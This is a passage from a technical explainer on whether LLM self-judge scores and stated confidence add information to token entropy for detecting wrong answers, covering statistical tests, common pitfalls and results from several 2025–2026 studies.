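Logistic regression can detect only the patterns that its equation allows. Conditional mutual information defines added information without assuming any equation. If C is correctness, X the entropy features and J the judge score, it is

I(C; J | X) = H(C | X) − H(C | X, J)

H(C | X) is the average uncertainty about whether an answer is correct when the entropy features are known, and H(C | X, J) is the average uncertainty when the judge score is also known. Both apply the entropy formula given earlier to the probabilities that the answer is correct or wrong.

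In the first table, low-entropy answers have a 90% chance of being correct, which is an uncertainty of 0.325 nats. High-entropy answers have a 50% chance, or 0.693 nats. The average uncertainty is 0.509 nats. Knowing Judge B's verdict lowers it to 0.465, so the conditional mutual information is 0.044 nats (0.063 bits) for Judge B, compared with 0 for Judge A.

The drop in log loss on the test set estimates conditional mutual information, because H(C | X) is the lowest average log loss that any model can achieve with X. The estimate is too low if the full model does not capture a pattern in the judge score, and it can be too high if the base model does not capture a pattern in entropy that correlates with the judge score. Adding curved terms to the regressions, or replacing them with a more flexible method such as decision trees, can show whether either is happening.

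### Why the usual test for AUROCs misleads

DeLong and colleagues' 1988 test, which many researchers would use to compare the two models' AUROCs, fails when researchers fit and test nested models on the same data. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains that the test divides the difference between two AUROCs by an estimate of its standard error and treats the result as normally distributed. Demler and colleagues showed in 2012 that the difference is not normally distributed if the new signal is useless, because the signal's coefficient is then close to 0 and both models rank the answers almost identically.

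The test then misses many real gains. Vickers and colleagues generated 2,000 sets of 500 patients for each of many combinations of two markers. When the second marker was useless, the DeLong test was significant in at most 0.6% of the sets, far below the intended 5%. When both markers had an AUROC of about 0.58 and were uncorrelated, the likelihood-ratio test for the second marker's contribution was significant in 91% of the sets, and the DeLong test in only 36%.

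Pepe and colleagues show the same problem with data on 284 patients who might have a narrowed kidney artery. They added a blood measurement, serum creatinine, to a score based on age, weight and a physical sign. When they added noise to the measurement, its coefficient was still significant (p = 0.009), but the DeLong test gave p = 0.12, so a researcher relying on that test would have concluded that the measurement didn't help.

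They also prove that the two tests test the same hypothesis. When each model gives the true probability of disease for the signals it uses, the AUROCs are equal only if the new signal never changes that probability. They therefore recommend testing the coefficient once, then estimating the gain with a confidence interval. For the original creatinine measurement, the AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.01 to 0.08.

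Chen and colleagues object that the fault lies in how researchers use the DeLong test, which assumes two frozen models and a separate test set. Their simulations met these conditions, as does the procedure above, and gave false alarm rates close to 5%. But their simulated scores had correlations of at most 0.6, whereas two nested models that differ only by a nearly useless signal give almost identical scores. Even on a separate test set, a non-significant DeLong result is therefore weak evidence that the judge adds nothing.

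Another option is a permutation test, which compares the observed gain with the gains on shuffled data. *A Permutation Test Approach to Provide Exact Inference for Incremental Gain* (Saha-Chaudhuri, Cheung and Katki, 2020) reports simulations in which the test's error rate and power were similar to those of the likelihood-ratio test.

The interval is useful even when the test finds no significant gain, because it shows how large a gain the data still allow. *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma*, a study of blood counts as signs of womb cancer, reports the intervals for this reason, although it found no significant contribution from any of its six measures. An interval from −0.002 to 0.005 would suggest that a judge isn't worth an extra call, but one from −0.02 to 0.06 would only show that the test needs more answers.

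### Common faults and how to spot them

UCSF's *Logistic Regression* (2020), a biostatistics lecture, lists four assumptions behind these models: the equation is right, the outcomes are independent, the measurements have no errors, and no important predictor is missing. Tests of judge scores often violate at least one of these assumptions.

A weak baseline exaggerates how much the judge score adds. If the baseline contains only mean entropy, the judge score may seem to add information that the sum of entropies or the lowest token probability would have supplied without another model call. For Ministral-3 8B on MATH, the sum predicted errors much better than the mean. When the baseline is too weak, the gain from the judge score shrinks as the developer adds more features to it. Answer length should be one of those features, because a judge with verbosity bias may contribute little information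 beyond length.

Choosing the best signal on the test set also inflates the measured gain. If a developer tests 20 judge prompts that add nothing to entropy, each at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one prompt looks significant. A gain that disappears on new questions is a sign of this fault. The developer should choose the prompt, the model and the features on the training set, and use the test set only once.

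Several answers to the same question are not independent evidence. If a model answers each of 100 questions ten times and usually gets a question either right or wrong every time, the data are closer to 100 observations than to 1,000. The coefficient may still be about right, but the likelihood-ratio test will give significant results too often. A sign of this problem is that the confidence interval becomes much wider when the bootstrap draws whole questions instead of single answers. In that case the developer should rely on the wider interval, or run the likelihood-ratio test on one answer per question.

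Hard questions tend to produce high entropy, low judge scores and more errors. A judge that only recognised hard questions, without checking the answers, could therefore still improve on entropy alone, because two imperfect measures of difficulty are better than one. This gain is useful for deciding which answers a person should check, but it doesn't show that the judge can tell a correct answer from a wrong one, and it won't help to choose between several answers to one question. To test whether the judge is only measuring difficulty, a developer can sample several answers per question and compare correct and wrong answers only within the same question. If the gain disappears, the judge was measuring difficulty. Pooling an easy and a hard set of questions causes a similar problem, where the judge adds information on the pooled questions but not within each set.

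The last fault is to predict the judge's verdict instead of correctness. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B more than 7,000 trivia questions, recorded its stated confidence, and then asked it whether each answer was right. Adding stated confidence to the average token log-probability raised the AUROC for predicting the model's own yes or no from 0.668 to 0.832, with an LR of 839. Predicting the verdict suits their question, which is how models come to notice errors. But the model said yes to 68% of its wrong answers, so these figures don't show that stated confidence adds as much to the prediction of actual errors. A simple check for this fault is to change the judge prompt and see whether the outcome variable changes, since correctness labels don't depend on that prompt.

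## What experiments show the judge score adds

An experiment can show what a judge score adds to token entropy only if the judge graded the answers. *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) compared a model judge with token entropy on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. The judge was not shown the answers, and its AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

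### A judge that rated the question

The judge was Mistral Large, an open model with 123 billion parameters, and the answers came from four other models. In their published prompts, Sychev and colleagues ask Mistral Large to rate how difficult the question is, from high school to postgraduate level, and tell it not to answer. The score therefore does not depend on which model answered the question or whether the answer was right, although Sychev and colleagues describe the method as evaluating a response.

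Mistral Large's rating of a question's educational level didn't predict which questions these models got wrong. A postgraduate question may need only one well-known fact, while a school-level problem may need a calculation that a model can't do without writing it out. Sychev and colleagues didn't test whether a judge that reads the answer would detect errors, and their judge wasn't the model that wrote the answers. They also didn't combine the rating with token entropy, so the result doesn't show whether the rating adds information.

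The entropy results are more useful. The models replied with only an option number, so entropy covers just one or two tokens. The table shows the AUROC of entropy for predicting errors.

| Questions | Qwen 1.5B | Phi-4 | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Few reasoning steps | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
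| Many reasoning steps | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.77 |

Entropy predicted errors better in biology than in mathematics for all four models. A judge that could check calculations could therefore improve predictions more in mathematics, at least when the model answers without showing its work.

Mistral Large also produced the labels for reasoning steps, in response to a third prompt. Entropy predicted errors slightly less well on questions with many steps. A model's description of the question might help a developer decide how much to rely on entropy, even if the description can't predict errors by itself. A regression could include a term that multiplies the label by entropy. The differences are small, though, and may partly reflect the mix of subjects, since Mistral Large labelled about 90% of engineering questions as needing complex reasoning but only about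 half of philosophy questions.

### Two accounts of confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) takes two possible accounts of confidence from research on human and animal decisions. They differ on whether a model's judgement of its answer can add information to its token probabilities. In a first-order account, the same signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it. For a language model, that signal would be the token probabilities, so asking the model how sure it is would only return a noisier version of them. In a second-order account, the model evaluates the finished answer separately, using partly different information.

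The difference resembles the one between recall and recognition. Someone who can't recall a painter's name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. A model could likewise produce a wrong name and then, given the question and the whole answer, judge that they don't fit together.

A model can detect some of its own errors using token probabilities alone. Its most probable answer may have a probability of 0.95 on one question and 0.30 on another, and rejecting every answer below 0.40 would catch some errors. Kumaran and colleagues therefore go too far in their later study of error detection when they argue that a purely first-order system could not detect its own errors. They had the model choose the most probable token at every step, so its answer was always the one its token probabilities favoured. Error detection is compatible with both accounts, which differ in whether the model's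 self-assessment contains anything that the probabilities lack.

The same study offers some evidence that self-judgement adds information beyond token probabilities. After judging its answers to the trivia questions described earlier, Gemma 3 27B answered each question again with its verdict in view, and accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The first answers already followed the highest token probabilities, so the improvement must have come from something else. However, this improvement doesn't show that the verdicts help predict which first answers were wrong.

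### What a "yes" or a "no" is worth

Gemma confirmed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. In a typical 1,000 answers, 755 would be correct and 245 wrong:

| Gemma's verdict | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 740 | 167 | 18% |
| No | 15 | 78 | 84% |

A "no" verdict raises the probability of an error from 24.5% to about 84%, while a "yes" lowers it only to about 18%. The verdict is useful for finding some answers that are very likely wrong, but it flags only 9% of answers and misses two-thirds of the errors. Its AUROC is 0.65, compared with 0.76 for the average token log-probability and 0.74 for stated confidence.

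These figures depend on the task. Kumaran and colleagues also had Gemma decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On pairs where the right answer was "neither", Gemma confirmed 55% of its correct answers and 34% of its wrong ones. A "no" raised the probability of an error only from 41% to about 50%, and a "yes" lowered it to about 30%.

Another experiment tested whether Gemma could detect errors in answers it hadn't written, using wrong answers from GPT-4o to 1,929 of the trivia questions. The prompt presented each one as "the candidate's answer". Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the on-topic but clearly wrong ones, and 2% of the ones from an unrelated subject. It accepted 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions. A model's own errors are usually answers it finds plausible, so they are especially hard for it to catch.

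In the experiment described in the previous section, stated confidence improved the prediction of Gemma's verdict from an AUROC of 0.668 to 0.832. The difference was larger among wrong answers alone, where stated confidence predicted which errors Gemma would catch (0.74) but log-probability did not (0.48). Stated confidence and the verdict must therefore share something that log-probability lacks, as the second-order account predicts.

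Confidence scores and verdicts can agree without indicating whether the answer is right. For example, a model could give high confidence scores and favourable verdicts to all its answers about sport, and low scores and unfavourable verdicts to all its answers about opera, even if it was equally accurate on both subjects. The study reports how well log-probability and stated confidence each predict correctness, but not how well they predict it together.

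### The token after the answer

Hidden states can help show where stated confidence comes from. In the prompts that Kumaran and colleagues used for both studies, a line break comes after the answer and before the request for a confidence rating or a verdict. A language model processes each token using only that token and the text before it, so the hidden state at the line break can contain an assessment of the answer but can't depend on the request.

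Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma's hidden state at the line break after an answer contains an assessment of that answer. They calculated the average difference between Gemma's hidden states on high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this difference at the line break raised the confidence Gemma later stated, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the last token before the rating, the same change had the most effect in layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that Gemma forms an assessment right after the answer and retrieves it when it has to give a rating.

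The researchers then copied the hidden state at the line break from one question to another. Copying a state from a low-confidence answer lowered Gemma's confidence in a high-confidence answer, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Copying a state from another high-confidence answer did not lower it. Changes at the token just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities of the first answer token, did not affect stated confidence.

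Six measures based on the answer's token log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence therefore reflects much more than the token probabilities.

The study of error detection extends this finding to verdicts. A linear probe on the line break's hidden state predicted whether Gemma would output "yes" or "no" with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a regression that used log-probability, stated confidence and the answer's actual correctness. When Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the answer's tokens, Gemma could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and restoring the hidden state at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing the line break's state alone had no effect, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information.

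All of this explains how the model arrives at its confidence and its verdict, which may be wrong. The probe's score correlated 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with correctness. Adding the score to a regression predicting whether Gemma's second answer would be right improved the AUROC somewhat, from 0.915 to 0.934. The regression already included log-probability, stated confidence, the verdict, and the share of 20 sampled answers that matched the reference. A developer could not calculate that share without knowing the right answer, but including it makes it less likely that the probe was only detecting hard questions.

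### A nested test on correctness

Kumaran directly tested whether a model's stated confidence improves predictions of correctness beyond token probabilities alone. Four models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. The questions came from the science and mathematics part of MMLU-Pro and from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that Kumaran converted to a four-option format. In a separate call, the model saw the question and its answer again and rated its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In another call, it gave a number from 0 to 100. Both ratings are self-judge scores as well as stated confidence, because the model rates a finished answer that appears in the prompt.

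The baseline was the probability the model gave to the option it chose, after dividing the logits by a temperature fitted on other questions. The regressions predicted correctness from this probability, the phrase and the number. The table gives each signal's AUROC and its unique share of the variation that all three explained together.

| Questions and model | AUROC: probability | AUROC: phrase | AUROC: number | Unique: probability | Unique: phrase | Unique: number |
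|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 72% | 4% | 3% |
| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 31B | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 87% | 3% | 0% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleQA, Qwen3 235B | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 79% | 2% | 0% |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 58% | 13% | 1% |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 82% | 2% | 1% |
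| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 78% | 2% | 1% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 235B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 42% | 11% | 3% |

Together, the three signals explained little of the variation, with an R² between 0.035 and 0.218. Token probability uniquely accounted for 42% to 87% of that explained variation, while the median unique share for the two kinds of stated confidence was about 2%. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, asking for a confidence phrase added almost no information beyond the answer's own probability.

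Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro is a partial exception, because the phrase probably does improve prediction there, though only slightly. Its unique share of 11% corresponds to an R² of about 0.017. With 496 answers, this gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 12, well above the 3.84 needed for significance.

The median of 2% somewhat understates what stated confidence adds as a whole. Each regression included both the phrase and the number, so any variation that both explained counted as shared, even if the token probability didn't explain it. This can't matter much for Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, where all the shared variation came to only 10%. But the shared part was 44% for Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, so the phrase and the number together may have added noticeably more there than either one's unique share.

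### What remains of stated confidence

Kumaran also examined one rating at a time, using a straight line to predict the rating from the token probability and then subtracting the prediction to leave the part that the probability couldn't account for. For the phrases, this remainder had a median AUROC of 0.49 for correctness (range 0.40 to 0.58). When Kumaran reversed the procedure and removed the part of the token probability that the phrase could predict, the remainder still had a median AUROC of 0.69.

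In several cases, the remainder of stated confidence predicted correctness worse than guessing. Kumaran takes this as evidence that the remainder isn't a further sign of correctness, but there is also a simpler cause. Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 for 98.6% of its MMLU-Pro answers. When stated confidence hardly varies, subtracting a line that rises with token probability leaves scores that fall as token probability rises, so they rank the answers in nearly the reverse order. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.80 there, so an exact reversal would give 0.20, and the remainder's AUROC was 0.215. An AUROC below 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that high stated confidence was a sign of error. The nested regressions don't have this problem, and they are better evidence that stated confidence added little to token probability.

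In a later call, Kumaran asked the models whether to give each answer to a user or to abstain. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, its AUROC was 0.80 for the decision and 0.52 for correctness. Across eight models, four sets of questions and different wordings, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision. The token probability predicted both about equally well.

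This may explain why stated confidence helps so much in predicting Gemma's verdicts but so little in predicting its errors, since a verdict is also a decision about whether to stand by an answer. Results from probes on Gemma 4's hidden states fit this explanation. At the token after the answer, a probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but a probe for correctness reached only 0.66, about as good as the three output signals combined.

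### Why free-form answers may differ

Token probabilities are more informative for multiple-choice questions than for free-form answers, because each option can be written only one way and its probability can be compared directly with those of the other options. In a free-form answer, token probabilities also depend on the choice of wording, so a judge score can add more.

The previous section's formula for combining two signals gives an estimate of how large this difference could be. In the first study of Gemma 3 27B on free-form trivia, average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.75 and stated confidence had 0.71. Log-probability explained about 8% of the variation in stated confidence, a correlation of about 0.29. If three-quarters of the answers were correct, as in the later study, the correlation was about 0.19 among the correct answers and also among the wrong ones. The best combination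 would then have an AUROC of about 0.79, which is 0.04 higher than log-probability alone.

For the same model on the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, the formula predicts a gain of less than 0.01. The correlation between the signals was similar there (0.32), but the phrase's AUROC was only 0.56, and most of its margin over chance (0.5) comes from its correlation with the token probability. This prediction is consistent with the small unique share in the regressions.

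The wrong options on SimpleQA may also have made judging harder. In 76% to 84% of their errors, the models chose the option closest in meaning to the right answer, and Gemma's trivia verdicts were least reliable on plausible wrong answers. The predicted gain of 0.04 is only an estimate, because ratings on a ten-point scale aren't normally distributed, but it does show that the multiple-choice result may not apply to written answers. P(True) might also behave differently from the phrases and numbers used in these experiments, since the two kinds of score can disagree widely for the same model.

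### Why low correlation is not enough

Self-judge scores can be nearly unrelated to token entropy and still add nothing to it. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) compared the two signals to find out whether a model could learn from questions it already answers perfectly. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model not trained to follow instructions, wrote eight solutions to each question. The researchers kept only the questions on which all eight were correct, then ranked the solutions by mean token entropy, lowest first, and separately by self-judge score. For the self-judge score, the same model compared every pair of solutions, and each solution's score was the share of comparisons it won.

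The table shows the average rank correlations within a question, including those with Qwen3-30B as a stronger outside judge. The arithmetic task consists of long sums and differences.

| Rankings compared | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Self-judge and low entropy | +0.16 | −0.20 |
| Self-judge and stronger judge | +0.15 | −0.20 |
| Low entropy and stronger judge | +0.44 | +0.56 |

The weak correlation between the self-judge and entropy could mean that the two signals complement each other, or that the self-judge's scores are noise, since random numbers are also uncorrelated with entropy. The comparison with the stronger judge suggests that much of the self-judge's ranking was noise or bias. On GSM8K, the self-judge tended to prefer the solutions that the stronger judge ranked lower. Hiss and colleagues also showed each pair in only one order, so position bias may have affected the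 ranking.

Every solution in this experiment was correct, so there were no errors to predict. The correlations reflect preferences among correct solutions, which can vary in clarity or length, and they may differ when some answers are wrong.

Even with the same correlation, how much the judge adds would depend on how well it predicts errors. Suppose entropy has an AUROC of 0.76 and its correlation with the judge score is −0.20 among correct answers and among wrong ones. The best combination reaches an AUROC of 0.84 if the judge's own AUROC is 0.70, but only 0.765 if the judge can't tell correct answers from wrong ones at all.

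Hiss and colleagues trained the small model on these rankings. With one training method, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 67.8% to 55.4% with the self-judge's ranking and rose to 70.5% with the entropy ranking. With another method, both rankings helped, but entropy helped more (71.2% against 69.3%). These results suggest that the self-judge's preferences were a poor guide for training, though the judge was much weaker than the models people use now.

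### Models that reason before answering

Stated confidence did better in Kumaran's tests of reasoning models. These models often give their final answer a probability close to 1, whether or not it is correct. To measure doubt earlier, Kumaran usually cut the reasoning off after 95% of its length, asked for the current answer, and recorded the probabilities of the options. On SuperGPQA, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, the models had not yet settled on an option at that point, so Kumaran measured the probabilities after all the reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions with free-form answers, Kumaran calculated the score from the log-probability of the answer.

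The model saw its full reasoning when it rated its confidence. Token probabilities were available for two of the four reasoning models, in seven combinations of model and benchmark. These are the AUROCs for correctness:

| Model and questions | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, SuperGPQA | 0.58 | 0.63 |
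| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 235B, SuperGPQA | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of the seven cases, including all three on the two hardest benchmarks. In these four cases it very probably adds information to the token probability, because a signal with no extra information could not rank the answers better. The difference was largest for Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, where the model's token probability had an AUROC of 0.71 without reasoning but only 0.54 with reasoning.

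In the joint regressions, the token probability's unique contribution was small or negligible in five of the seven cases. The result for Gemini on MMLU-Pro, only 0.3% of the explained variation, is hard to believe. Kumaran takes this to mean that stated confidence already contained nearly all the information in the token probability. But the token probability ranked the answers better than stated confidence did (0.74 against 0.68), so it should have added more. The regression may have missed this contribution because it used the probability itself. If most probabilities were close to 1, a difference between 0.99 and 0.999 would barely count, even if it separated correct answers from wrong ones. Using the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), would spread these values out.

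The token probability in these tests is also a weak baseline, because it describes a single point at or near the end of the reasoning. A developer who runs an open reasoning model can calculate entropy over the whole text, including steps where the reasoning was uncertain or changed direction. In the large comparison by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, a trained classifier that used token-level statistics predicted errors slightly better than stated confidence did. Kumaran's results therefore show that a reasoning model's rating of its own answer can improve error prediction when combined with the probability of its final choice, but the rating might add much less when combined with entropy over the whole text.

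## How to combine the signals and use the result

To use token entropy and a self-judge score together, a developer needs a set of answers labelled for correctness and a method for combining the two scores into one. The developer also sets a threshold, and a person checks any answer whose combined score is above it.

### Averages, regressions and trees

A weighted average puts every score on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more confident, then multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. It has few weights, so a small number of labelled answers is enough to set them. But the result isn't a probability, so answers with an average of 0.8 may be right 95% of the time or 50% of the time.

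Logistic regression, used earlier to test for added information, also weights the scores, but it outputs an estimated probability of error. In its simplest form, a given change in one score always shifts the log-odds of error by the same amount, whatever the other scores are.

Tree ensembles don't have this restriction. A decision tree sorts answers with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the entropy is above 0.5 bits. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each built from a random sample of the labelled answers. Gradient boosting builds small trees one after another, each correcting some of the remaining errors. Trees can learn, for example, that a low P(True) matters most when entropy is low. Learning such patterns takes more labels, and trees may also learn patterns that exist only by chance in the training data.

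### From entropy and P(True) to a decision

Suppose a developer has fitted this regression to labelled answers:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.5 + 2.0 × H − 0.6 × L

Here p is the probability that the answer is wrong, H is the mean token entropy in bits, and L is the log-odds of P(True), which is ln(P(True) / (1 − P(True))). The coefficients are invented. For an answer with a mean token entropy of 0.3 bits and a P(True) of 0.95, L is 2.94. The right-hand side is −1.5 + 0.6 − 1.77, or −2.67, and applying the logistic function gives a p of about 0.06.

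| Answer | Entropy (bits) | P(True) | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| D | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

A and B have the same entropy, so only P(True) separates them.

The threshold for a review depends on costs. If a review costs $2 and an undetected error costs $20, accepting an answer costs 20p on average, so a review pays off when p is above 2/20, or 0.10. The developer should accept A and review the other three. If an error cost only $4, the threshold would be 0.50 and only D would need a review. Reviewers also miss some errors. If they catch a share s of them, the threshold is

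review cost / (s × cost of an error)

With s = 0.8, the threshold in the first case rises from 0.10 to 0.125.

This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Calibration matters less if staff can check a fixed number of answers a day, because they can start with the answer that has the highest error probability and work down.

Some organisations instead need to keep the error rate among accepted answers below a limit. The error rate on a small labelled sample can be low by chance, so *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* uses a statistical upper bound on the true rate. It picks the thresholds that accept the most correct answers while keeping this bound within the limit. The bound can be much higher than the observed rate. If none of 100 accepted answers is wrong, the 95% upper bound is still about 3%, because a system with a 3% error rate would get all 100 right about 5% of the time.

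### A test of combined scores on nine datasets

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) compares a weighted average, logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting on answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each language model answered 1,000 questions from each of five short-answer datasets (two on mathematics, two on facts and one on reading comprehension). It also attempted 1,052 programming problems from two datasets and wrote paragraphs about 500 rivers and 84 edible mushrooms.

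For short answers and programs, the combined signals were token-probability scores, agreement with ten extra answers, P(True) and stated confidence. For the paragraphs, the team scored each factual claim separately, using P(True), stated confidence and agreement with other paragraphs. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the short answers by comparing them with references. On a sample of 400, its labels matched one human annotator's 98.8% of the time and another's 96.2% of the time.

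The team pooled the two programming datasets, which left 32 model-task pairs. The best combined score had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 30 of them. The gains were small, averaging about 0.03. For programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the AUROC was 0.89 for the best combined score and 0.87 for the best single signal. The largest gain was 0.07, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenR1-Math, a set of mathematics problems.

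Chauhan and colleagues point out that they chose the best single signal using the test data, which makes it harder to beat. But they also report the best of the four combination methods in each case. For a developer, a fairer comparison would use one combination method chosen in advance. In their published figures, which are rounded to two decimals, logistic regression beat the best single signal in 25 of 32 cases, tied in five and lost in two.

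Combining the signals helped with as few as 100 labelled answers. The weighted average stopped improving after 100 to 200 labels and logistic regression usually after 200 to 300, while the tree methods kept improving for longer. A random forest was often slightly better in the end, but gradient boosting sometimes got worse with more data. The weighted average ranked answers well but was badly calibrated. Its expected calibration error for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the factual questions of SimpleQA was 0.42, compared with 0.08 for logistic regression and 0.05 for the random forest. Logistic regression is therefore a sensible first choice for setting a threshold based on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

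### What the judge score contributed

Even if a combination works well, that doesn't show that the judge scores helped. In two experiments on the short-answer tasks, Chauhan and colleagues removed some signals, but neither experiment removed only the judge scores.

In one test, they kept only six token-probability scores, which removed sampling and self-judging. The AUROC of the best combination fell by an average of 0.15 for the Gemini models and 0.03 for the GPT models. In the other test, they removed every score that needs token probabilities, including P(True). The average drop was only 0.03, which supports their conclusion that sampling alone does nearly as well. On mathematics, however, the average drop was 0.05, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash on OpenR1-Math it was 0.12.

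The AUROCs of the single signals give a better idea of when P(True) helped. The table's sampling column shows the best score based on repeated answers, and some of these scores also use token probabilities.

| Model and task | Mean token entropy | P(True) | Best sampling score | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenR1-Math | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenR1-Math | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
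| GPT-4o, OpenR1-Math | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini, OpenR1-Math | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, programs | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, programs | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, programs | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini, programs | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Across short answers and programs, P(True) beat mean token entropy in nine of 12 cases for the Gemini models but only three of 12 for the GPT models. Where its lead is large, P(True) very probably provides information that entropy doesn't. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on OpenR1-Math, no other signal had an AUROC above 0.75, so P(True) must account for much of the combined AUROC of 0.90. For GPT-4o on the same problems, the combined AUROC was only 0.02 higher than that of entropy alone, so P(True) can have added little.

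Part of the difference between the model families comes from a weak baseline. On SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 46% of the questions wrong, and the calibration error of its token-probability scores was also 0.46. The scores must therefore have been close to 1 for both correct and wrong answers, and almost any judge would add something to a signal that varies so little.

### Entropy with a correctness probe

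Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) show more directly which errors entropy misses. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, they used logistic regression to combine entropy with a different signal, a hidden-state probe that uses only the question. They tested the combination on trivia, biomedical and medical exam questions, with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

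On trivia, semantic entropy predicted errors better than the probe for Llama (0.884 against 0.813) and Ministral (0.823 against 0.750). The probe was better for Qwen (0.888 against 0.844), and the two tied for Gemma. The rank correlation between the two signals was between 0.34 and 0.54, so each contained some information that the other didn't.

Semantic entropy couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones when all of Qwen's sampled answers had the same meaning, because it was near zero in both cases. This happened on many trivia questions. The probe's risk scores for these answers still varied, and they were often higher for the wrong ones.

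Such errors matter most when a system is allowed few mistakes. With Ministral on biomedical questions, a system using entropy alone could reach a 15% error rate only by declining nearly every question. A stricter threshold didn't help, because the most confident answers included too many errors. With the probe, the system could reach lower error rates and still answer a useful share of questions. Combining the probe with entropy helped in most tests, but combining it with semantic entropy did not reliably help on the medical exam questions, which were the hardest. Phillips and colleagues also trained the regression on the same answers as the probe, which may have weakened the regression or made it rely too much on the probe. They did not test P(True), so it is unknown whether having the model judge its own answers would fix the same problem.

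### Stated confidence with agreement between answers

Without token probabilities, a developer can combine stated confidence with agreement between repeated answers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. The combined score is the unweighted average of two numbers, the share of answers that match the most common one and the average confidence the model stated with those answers. The table shows AUROCs.

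| Signal | Mathematics | Science and technical subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight answers | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight answers | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both signals, two answers | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both signals, eight answers | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Using both signals with two answers predicted errors better than using either signal alone with eight. Only 60 competition problems make up a third of the mathematics average, but the AUROC also rose on a set of 1,351 other problems, from 0.787 to 0.855.

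The choice of weights made little difference as long as both signals got some weight. Combining the signals helped most in mathematics and with few samples, where they were least correlated. This matches the earlier formula for two signals, which predicts a larger gain when the correlation is lower.

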